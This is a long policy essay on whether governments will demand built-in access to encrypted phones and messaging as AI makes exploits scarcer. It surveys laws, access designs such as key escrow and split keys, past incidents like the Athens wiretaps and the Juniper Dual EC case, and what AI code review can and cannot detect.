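In June 2025 the European Commission published a roadmap on police access to data. It promised a further plan in 2026 to identify and assess technologies that would allow lawful access to encrypted data, and better decryption tools for Europol from 2030. The roadmap does not oblige companies to do anything, and the decryption tools are closer to code-breaking and hacking than to a mandate for built-in access.

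A separate EU proposal from 2022 would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for child abuse material. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped compulsory scanning from their own position, after years of failing to agree on it. In March 2025 the French National Assembly rejected a measure that would have made encrypted messaging services give police readable messages in drug cases.

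The US has no federal law of this kind. CALEA covers carriers and exempts messaging apps, and the 2020 Senate bill never passed. American officials have also objected when an ally demanded built-in access. President Trump compared the British notice to something you hear about with China.

#### The reasons officials gave

All of these measures predate April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, so none can be a response to a shortage of exploits caused by AI. Ministers justified them by citing terrorism, child abuse, organised crime and the spread of encryption.

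No government appears to have cited scarcer exploits as its reason for a mandate since then, but this is weak evidence against Green. An agency that admitted it could no longer hack the latest iPhone would show its targets which phone to buy. Officials are more likely to blame encryption for the lost access, as they did before.

The first new powers governments sought after Mythos were for hacking. The 16 August edition of this week in security (2026) reported Green's warning alongside the US plan to let private companies hack criminal groups and Germany's plan to give its spy agencies wider hacking powers. Both plans rely on hackers still finding ways in. A government is likely to try more hacking before it confronts Apple, unless it already has the legal power to give Apple an order.

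### What could decide the outcome

A terrible crime is the most likely reason for a legislature to set aside its doubts, though Australia's experience suggests that fear of an attack can be enough. If police told the public that a phone they couldn't read contained the names of a killer's accomplices, and no company could sell them a way in, politicians would find it much harder to defend the phone's maker than they did in 2016. The pressure would be strongest in the first weeks, before anyone knew whether the phone held anything useful.

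A precedent in one country would also make it easier for other governments to demand access. Once Apple had built a tool for one government, it could no longer tell others that the tool didn't exist. Green argued in 2025 that if Apple gave in to the UK, China would have no reason not to ask for the same, perhaps for iMessage. Apple has far more customers in China than in the UK and makes many of its phones in China, so it would find a Chinese demand much harder to refuse.

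But fear of that precedent also leads governments to oppose each other's mandates. Swire and Ahmad call this the "least trusted country" problem, because if every country can demand a key, users are only as safe as the least trustworthy government that holds one. The US government had good reason to object to the British notice, because it could have exposed Americans' backups. Green and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, want Congress to forbid US companies to build backdoors at a foreign government's request. If a foreign government then demanded one from Apple, the company would have to break one country's law to obey the other's, and could not comply quietly.

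Governments also depend on the products they would weaken. In early 2025 the Swedish government was preparing a law to make services such as Signal and WhatsApp store messages so that police could request them. Sweden's armed forces, which had told their staff to use Signal for unclassified conversations, objected that the law would create weaknesses that others could exploit. Swire, Ahmad and Michael Specter make a broader objection in their latest article, in a passage Schneier reprints: end-to-end encryption also protects remote logins, private networks and the "zero trust" systems that US and EU law now require. This argument is strong against a broad ban but weaker against a narrow law that names a few phone makers and messaging apps, which a legislature is more likely to pass.

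If the US mandated built-in access, foreign governments might distrust American software, and Green thinks they might stop using it altogether. He also doubts that Washington could use secret backdoors to spy on those governments, as it might once have done, because others could now find the backdoors with AI. He thinks the new weaknesses would mainly affect the country that demanded them. The US sells much of the software the rest of the world runs on, so it has more foreign business to lose than Canada or Australia.

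Companies can threaten to leave, but the effect depends on what they withdraw. Signal's president said it would leave Sweden rather than comply, which would have ended any hope police had of getting messages from Signal there and deprived the armed forces of a tool. When Apple withdrew its backup setting in the UK, police gained access to data and most iPhone owners noticed no change. Green attributes the difference to how many people use a feature. He thinks a government can force the removal of a feature that 1% or 2% of customers have turned on with little political backlash, but not one that half or more use. If he is right, optional protections are the most vulnerable to government demands, and Apple could make its backups safer from a future notice by encrypting them fully by default.

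Courts are a stronger barrier to built-in access in Europe than in the US. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian order that Telegram help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism. The court accepted that Telegram could do this only by weakening encryption for everyone, and held that a duty to do so was disproportionate to its purpose. The ruling guides courts in every country bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, including the UK and all EU members. A government could argue that the ruling doesn't cover a method that affects only the suspect, but judges would have to decide whether such a method exists.

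These obstacles make a broad new mandate unlikely in the US or the EU in the next two years, unless a major attack creates political support for one. In the UK and Australia, if the government lost access to phones, a minister could order companies to restore it under existing law. The public might learn of the order only through a leak or the sudden removal of a feature.

### How to tell whether Green is right

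Officials demanded access before any shortage of exploits, so another speech about encryption would be weak evidence that a shortage was driving their demands. A change in what they ask for would be better evidence. If Green is right, they will ask more often for what exploits used to supply, such as a named suspect's live messages or the contents of their locked phone. If new proposals instead call for scanning everyone's messages for child abuse, the demands probably still have their older causes.

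The order of events matters too. If forensic companies lost the ability to open current iPhones in 2027, and police associations that had been quiet for years began to lobby for a mandate a few months later, that would fit the prediction well, especially if the associations cited models that their tools could no longer open. Demands that grew before the tools failed would need another explanation. The tools had not failed by October 2026, when Schneier relayed the report that GrayKey's maker could get past the iPhone's automatic reboot.

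In the US, it would be especially revealing if prosecutors took an All Writs Act case over a locked phone to an appeals court because no vendor had offered help in the meantime. The shortage would then have produced a ruling that exploits prevented in 2016 and 2020. Agency budgets would be a less visible sign. An agency giving up on hacking would spend less on exploits and more on lobbying or on substitutes such as informants, while one that still expected to get in would probably pay more for each exploit.

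Green expects remote exploits for current phones to become rare by August 2028. If that happens and agencies turn to seized devices, cloud warrants and informants without pressing harder for built-in access, his prediction that governments would demand it will look doubtful. If agencies do press harder and legislatures still refuse, Green will have been right about the demand, but the refusals would suggest that the experts' warnings mattered more than he feared they would.

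## Can built-in access be made safe when AI searches for weaknesses?

Nobody has shown how to build safe access into encrypted messaging. AI can find errors in an access mechanism and help prove that its code is correct, but it can't guarantee that the people who control the mechanism are honest. Designs that open only a phone the police already hold are easier to defend because a stolen key would not expose everyone at once, but no major phone maker has deployed one.

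### Whom each design relies on

Every design gives someone other than the user a way to open the data. The designs differ in who that is and how much a single failure could expose.

| Design | What police get | Who must be honest and careful | What a failure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrowed key | Messages or stored data | The key holder | Everything encrypted for that key |
| Split key | Messages or stored data | Enough holders to block a bad request | The same, if enough holders fail together |
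| Hidden participant | New messages in one chat | The messaging company | New messages of any user an intruder chooses |
| On-device scanning | Reports of matching content | Whoever decides what the software looks for | Private content that has nothing to do with crime |
| Physical possession | Data on one seized phone | The maker and whoever approves requests | Phones that a thief already holds |

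With key escrow, the app encrypts each message with a new key, then encrypts that key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent. Police who intercept the message take the second encrypted key and a warrant to the agent, who decrypts the key for them.

Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ proposed the hidden participant, or ghost protocol, in 2018. A messaging company's servers tell each phone which encryption keys belong to the people in a chat, so the company could add a police key and suppress the notice that someone has joined. Messages would still be encrypted end to end, but one of the ends would be a police computer. Some apps let users compare security codes or check a public log of keys, which could reveal the extra member. The company would have to defeat those checks for the target, and other users could no longer be sure that the checks worked for them.

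Apple announced the best-known scanning system in August 2021. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026) describes how iPhones would have compared photos bound for iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple would have examined an account only after about 30 matches, using another automatic check and then human reviewers. Within 48 hours of the matching code's publication, researchers had made images that matched falsely and altered others to escape detection. Apple said its later checks would catch the false matches, but it eventually abandoned the system. Users would also have had to trust whoever supplied the fingerprints, because a phone cannot distinguish the fingerprint of an abuse image from that of a protest poster.

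The computer scientist Stefan Savage designed a system that lets police unlock a phone only if they physically possess it. The phone stores its own unlocking secret, so no central vault holds the secrets for millions of phones. Police must keep the phone for a set period before the mechanism works, and they need the maker's authorisation for that particular phone. A message on the screen then tells the owner about the attempt. Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar proposal without the waiting period or the message.

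### One request for a split key

Splitting a key relies on a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three bodies should be able to recover it. The phone picks a random line with height 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 4x. It gives each body the line's height at one other point: 11 at x = 1, 15 at x = 2 and 19 at x = 3. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a line through only one of them could have any height at x = 0. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. If three bodies must agree, the phone uses a parabola instead of a line.

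*Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) applies the method to recordings from security cameras. A similar procedure for a phone might have five key holders, such as a court, the phone's maker, a privacy regulator, a police authority and a university, and require any three to approve:

1. The phone encrypts its data with a random key and splits the key into five shares. It encrypts each share so that only one holder can read it, and stores the encrypted shares.
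2. Police seize the phone, obtain a warrant and copy the encrypted shares.
3. They send each holder its share, the warrant and proof of which phone they have.
4. Each holder checks the request, then either refuses it or decrypts the share and signs an approval.
5. Once three holders have approved, a secure computer combines their shares and recovers the key.
6. Police decrypt the phone, and a log records every step.

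Splitting the key greatly reduces the risk if the holders fail independently. If an intruder has a 2% chance each year of compromising any one holder, a single escrow agent would be compromised about once in 50 years. The chance that at least three of five holders are compromised in the same year is about 1 in 13,000. But if all five run the same software, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw in it, the overall risk is at least 1% a year. AI makes such a shared flaw easier to find, so the holders would need different software as well as different owners.

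The mathematics also doesn't stop three holders from agreeing to open a phone they should not. The camera system treats any approval by enough members as legitimate. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (2016) describes an earlier design in which telephone companies act only on requests signed by every agency involved. That design still fails if all the agencies collude, which is a real possibility if they answer to the same government.

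### The objections in "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the most influential case against built-in access. Its first objection is that access would undo recent improvements in security. Modern messaging apps use forward secrecy, deleting each temporary key soon after use, so an intruder who breaks in today cannot read traffic recorded last year. An escrow agent's key has to open old messages, so whoever steals it can read any traffic recorded while it was in use. In some systems, the key that decrypts a message can also create one, so an agency that received the key could forge messages from the suspect.

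The second objection is complexity. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add access features and make them work together. Outsiders would find the features hard to test because police would use them secretly.

The third is that the keys would attract the most capable attackers. Engineers normally protect such valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them, but Abelson and colleagues thought police wanted access too quickly for that. Their argument is less convincing for split keys than for offline ones. If each of five holders can answer an urgent request within an hour 90% of the time, at least three will do so about 99% of the time. Checking requests from thousands of police forces around the world would be harder.

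Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle, because somebody would have to decide which countries' police get access, and criminals could still install an app from a country that doesn't require built-in access. No cryptographic design can solve either problem.

The objections apply much more strongly to messages than to seized phones. The data on a phone must stay readable to its owner, so access to it does not require giving up forward secrecy. Many companies already keep spare keys to their employees' laptops. Abelson and colleagues accept this but argue that a method that works inside one company cannot easily be extended to every police force and phone in the world.

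### How designers reply

The designers' best reply is that users already depend on a few extremely valuable keys, such as the one Apple uses to sign iPhone software. A thief who stole that key could try to put spyware on any iPhone. Savage argues that a maker could guard an unlocking key just as well by requiring several employees to approve each use and recording what they do. Someone who stole the unlocking key would also need the phone to use it.

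Matthew Green objects that makers use their update keys only occasionally. If police made 50,000 unlocking requests a year, staff would have to use the key about 200 times every working day, which would create many more chances for a corrupt employee to misuse it or a forged request to get through. Mayank Varia, another cryptographer, has suggested handling the requests in batches, as often as the maker releases updates. That would answer much of Green's objection, and a murder investigation can often wait a month, but batching would be too slow for a kidnapping. *Seldom* (2024), which proposes a network that can selectively identify anonymous users, lists swift access in cases of imminent danger as one of its conditions for an acceptable system.

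Other designers try to make abuse expensive or visible. Charles Wright and Varia would weaken each message's encryption just enough that it could be broken with an expensive computation. Anyone wanting access would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more up front, then between $1,000 and $1 million per message. That would keep out ordinary criminals but not a rich hostile government. The cost per message could also fall if AI found a better way to do the computation. A method 256 times faster would reduce the cost of breaking a $1 million message to about $3,900.

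Green himself helped design ARLEAS, in which police can decrypt a message only after a judge approves and a public ledger records proof of the request. A corrupt judge could still approve a bad request, but could not hide that it had happened. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (2019) proposes a system in which police need approval from several institutions and must then physically find devices belonging to randomly chosen citizens. An agency could not quietly do this thousands of times, though it might intimidate the citizens.

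These proposals counter the claim that every form of access must work like a master key, but they aren't yet products. The cryptographer Eran Tromer found a flaw in Ozzie's plausible design almost immediately. Police had no way to check whether the code on a seized phone's screen belonged to that phone. A criminal could hand over a fake phone displaying the code of a victim's stolen one, then receive the victim's unlocking code when police typed it into the fake. Savage calls his own design preliminary, and Monteiro reports that researchers on both sides agree that no proposal is ready for the billions of people who use smartphones.

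### Is security the only question?

Monteiro, a legal scholar at Yale, nevertheless thinks opponents of built-in access rely too heavily on security. If the only objection is that criminals might get in, a sufficiently secure design would answer it. Monteiro argues that privacy must involve more than keeping criminals out, but does not claim to define it.

The most original part of the argument is a hypothetical trade in which a legislature requires phone makers to adopt Savage's design but forbids police to buy hacking tools. Phones would have a new weakness, but the exploit market would lose customers who now pay to keep flaws secret, so overall security might improve. Someone who equates privacy with security would then have to say that privacy had increased, even though the law required phones that the state could open. The legislature could also offset the risk by allowing phone searches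 only for serious crimes.

A defender of the security argument can reasonably answer that a careful calculation would include the risk of a later government quickly repealing the limits while the mechanism stays in a billion phones. Foreign governments would also keep buying exploits, so the market might shrink very little. Monteiro's trade therefore looks less attractive once the calculation covers more than the first few years.

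Monteiro also points out that many opponents of built-in access accept lawful hacking, although hacking tools endanger people who are not suspects. In 2017 a hacker took 900 gigabytes of data from Cellebrite. But lawful hacking adds no new flaws, so Bellovin and colleagues' position is consistent on security grounds, at least if police report the flaws they use.

The reaction to Apple's scanning system supports Monteiro better. Several experts behind *Keys Under Doormats* wrote that scanning everyone's private data without suspicion "crosses a red line". They also found security problems, but did not claim that the system was less secure than scanning the same photos on Apple's servers.

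If every home had a recorder that nobody could hack and that opened only for a valid warrant, many people would still object that the state should not make them keep a record of their conversations in case it later becomes interested in them. This suggests Monteiro is right that security alone cannot settle the question. But it doesn't show that the objection outweighs the need to investigate a murder, and Monteiro offers no way to weigh the two. For now, security is a sufficient reason to refuse a mandate for access to encrypted messages, because no design is secure enough.

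### What happened to real access systems

#### Vodafone Greece

In 2004 intruders used Vodafone Greece's wiretapping functions to tap the phones of the prime minister and about 100 other people. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis) reconstructs how the intruders did it. The company's Ericsson telephone switches could run one program to copy calls and a second, optional one to record which taps had a warrant. A 2003 upgrade had installed the first, but Vodafone had not bought the second, so it could not compare the active taps with the authorised ones.

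The intruders altered 29 of the roughly 1,760 blocks of code in a switch. Their software sent copies of calls to a set of prepaid phones and hid itself when technicians listed the running programs. The software was discovered only because it interfered with some text messages in January 2005. The taps ran for about seven months, from August 2004 to March 2005, although Abelson and colleagues say they ran for ten. Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed before investigators could trace its users, and the company later lost records that might have identified them.

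It is still not proven who did it. Greece issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official in 2015, and a prosecutor proposed a trial the next year, according to Statewatch. In The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015), an anonymous former US intelligence official said that the NSA had installed the taps with Greek approval for the Athens Olympics, then secretly kept using them. The NSA has not confirmed the account. If it is true, the main failure was an authorised user exceeding its authority, which better code might not have prevented.

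#### Juniper

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, a US maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls, which companies and governments used to encrypt traffic between offices. The firewalls generated their keys with Dual EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted as a standard.

Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. From a secret number s, it produces output based on sQ and a new secret based on sP. Normally nobody can compute the new secret from the output. But someone who chose the points so that P = eQ, and kept e, can multiply the output point by e. Since e × sQ = sP, this reveals the next secret and so all later output. The generator drops two bytes from each output, so the attacker has to try at most 65,536 values for the missing bytes.

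The intruder had replaced only Juniper's Q and some related constants. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, put their own constants into a real firewall and showed that they could decrypt a recorded session without any other traffic. A second generator should have hidden Dual EC's output, but a bug disabled it. Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015), that the bug predated the unauthorised change.

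We therefore know that someone made the traffic decryptable and needed to change very little to do so. No one has proven that the NSA held a secret key to the original standard, or that Juniper's bug was deliberate. In 2021 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had pressed Juniper to include Dual EC and that investigators blamed Chinese hackers for the later change. If both claims are right, Chinese hackers took over a means of access intended for the US government.

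#### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to that government had stolen call records from several telephone companies, intercepted some private communications, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. If China knew which numbers the FBI was tapping, it could work out which of its spies had been discovered.

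The public evidence does not establish that the hackers broke in through a backdoor, though critics often describe the case that way. A senior FBI official said the hackers had reached the wiretap systems that carriers maintain under CALEA, according to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024). But these systems were not always the way in, because at two companies the hackers had explored other parts of the network first. The case is better evidence for the third objection in *Keys Under Doormats*, that stored access attracts spies, than for the claim that CALEA let the hackers in.

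The US government has been slower to require security than access. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA also obliges carriers to protect their systems from intruders. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, supported the ruling, but the commission withdrew it that November. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026 would create only voluntary standards, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

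In 2026, intruders broke into a network that the FBI uses to manage wiretaps, and officials classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders exploited the FBI's security controls through an internet provider's equipment. CPO Magazine relayed a Wall Street Journal report that investigators suspected hackers linked to the Chinese government, but the FBI had not publicly named anyone.

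None of these systems split its keys among independent bodies or required possession of a phone, but the cases are still relevant to designs that do. In Greece, the intruders avoided the logs, so any log would have to run outside the system it monitors. At the FBI, intruders reached data that police had already collected, and no access design protects evidence after its release.

### What AI review could check

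AI could have helped find some of the errors in these systems. Abelson and colleagues note that a well-known cryptographic protocol published in 1978 had a flaw that went unnoticed for 17 years. AI can now search a published design for such flaws before anyone deploys it, then search the code after every change. For the split-key phone, it could also help prove that the software never releases a phone's key unless three different holders have signed a request that names that phone.

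Such a proof would have stopped Tromer's attack on Ozzie's design only if the rule also required evidence that the code came from the phone in police hands. AI might suggest the missing requirement, but nobody could be certain that the list of requirements was complete.

A proof also can't establish that a request is lawful or justified. If a detective lies to a judge, the judge's digital signature on the warrant is still genuine. In some countries, a request to identify a protester would be legal. Between 1996 and 2006, insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people, including judges and journalists, and correct software would have carried out those insiders' commands too. In 2022, Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency requests. AI makes such forgeries easier to write in any language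 and format. It might also help key holders spot unusual requests, but a holder that refused all of them would delay the response to some real emergencies.

Intruders can run the same searches as the reviewers, but defenders can search before release, and an access mechanism may be small enough to prove correct. The mechanism is surrounded by larger systems, however, and an attacker who cannot break the key-splitting code could look for a flaw in a key holder's email server or in the laptop of an employee who approves requests.

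The cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies reported to the US government in 2026 also make long-lived keys look riskier. A messaging app changes its keys constantly, which limits what one computationally demanding attack can reveal, but a successful attack on an escrow agent's key would expose every recorded message that relied on it. Splitting the escrow key among several holders would not help, because the attacker would calculate it from the matching public key without needing any holder's share.

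### Would AI expose a secret backdoor?

Green expects other countries to use AI to find secret US backdoors. That is likely for a backdoor disguised as an ordinary coding mistake, because AI reviewers look for the same mistakes whether or not someone made them deliberately. Microsoft's test with planted flaws also suggests this, though an intelligence agency would hide its backdoor more carefully. Reviewers could report such a flaw and have it fixed without learning who put it there.

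A backdoor in a mathematical constant is harder to expose. An AI reviewer could have noticed that a Juniper update changed Q without explanation, and that Dual EC's output was leaking. It could not have shown from Q alone that someone knew the matching e, because calculating e is the hard problem the encryption relies on. At most, it could have warned that nobody had explained where the constant came from. That should be enough reason for a cautious maker to replace the constant.

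Other backdoors may never appear in the code under review. In 2024 an engineer discovered one in XZ Utils, a compression tool used on Linux, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. The attacker had hidden the harmful code in test files, and only the released package contained the script that activated it. AI could compare every package with its source code, which few people had time to do. It would still miss an altered update sent to one suspect's phone, or a change on a company's private server, unless it could examine that phone or server.

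When the law openly requires an access mechanism, AI reviewers can only look for ways to misuse it, because its existence is already public and the maker cannot remove it as it would a flaw. Publishing the design would let independent researchers help, and it should not endanger a good design, because the security of a good design depends on its keys. The UK's secret notices are the worst arrangement for review, because a company may not reveal what it has built, even though the law itself is public. If AI found the mechanism, users would learn of it, but the company would still have to obey the notice.

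### Built-in access compared with unfixed flaws

A built-in mechanism at least has safeguards, whereas anyone who finds a secret flaw can use it. If an agency relies on one secret flaw at a time, and an outsider has a 5% chance of finding it each year, the chance of at least one such failure in ten years is about 40%. A built-in mechanism with a 1% chance of failing each year would have a ten-year risk of under 10%.

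But the failures may differ greatly in size. A rediscovered flaw may affect only certain models, and the maker can patch it. A failed escrow system could expose years of messages from every user, and patching it would not make stolen messages secret again. In this invented example, the built-in mechanism does more expected harm if its typical failure is more than about four times as damaging as a rediscovered flaw. That is easy to imagine for escrowed messages but less likely for a seized-phone design, where the intruder also has to obtain each phone.

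When a phone has hundreds of hidden flaws, one carefully guarded access mechanism may add little to the danger. As makers use AI to remove those flaws, agencies want built-in access more, but the mechanism also becomes a larger share of the remaining risk. It is then one of the few ways left into the phone, and attackers will concentrate on it.

A mandate for built-in access would not necessarily end the secrecy about flaws. Police might need fewer exploits, but intelligence agencies would still want them for foreign targets who use other products or whose phones they can't seize. Unless a law also limited agencies' stockpiles of exploits, users would face risks from both the built-in access and the undisclosed flaws.
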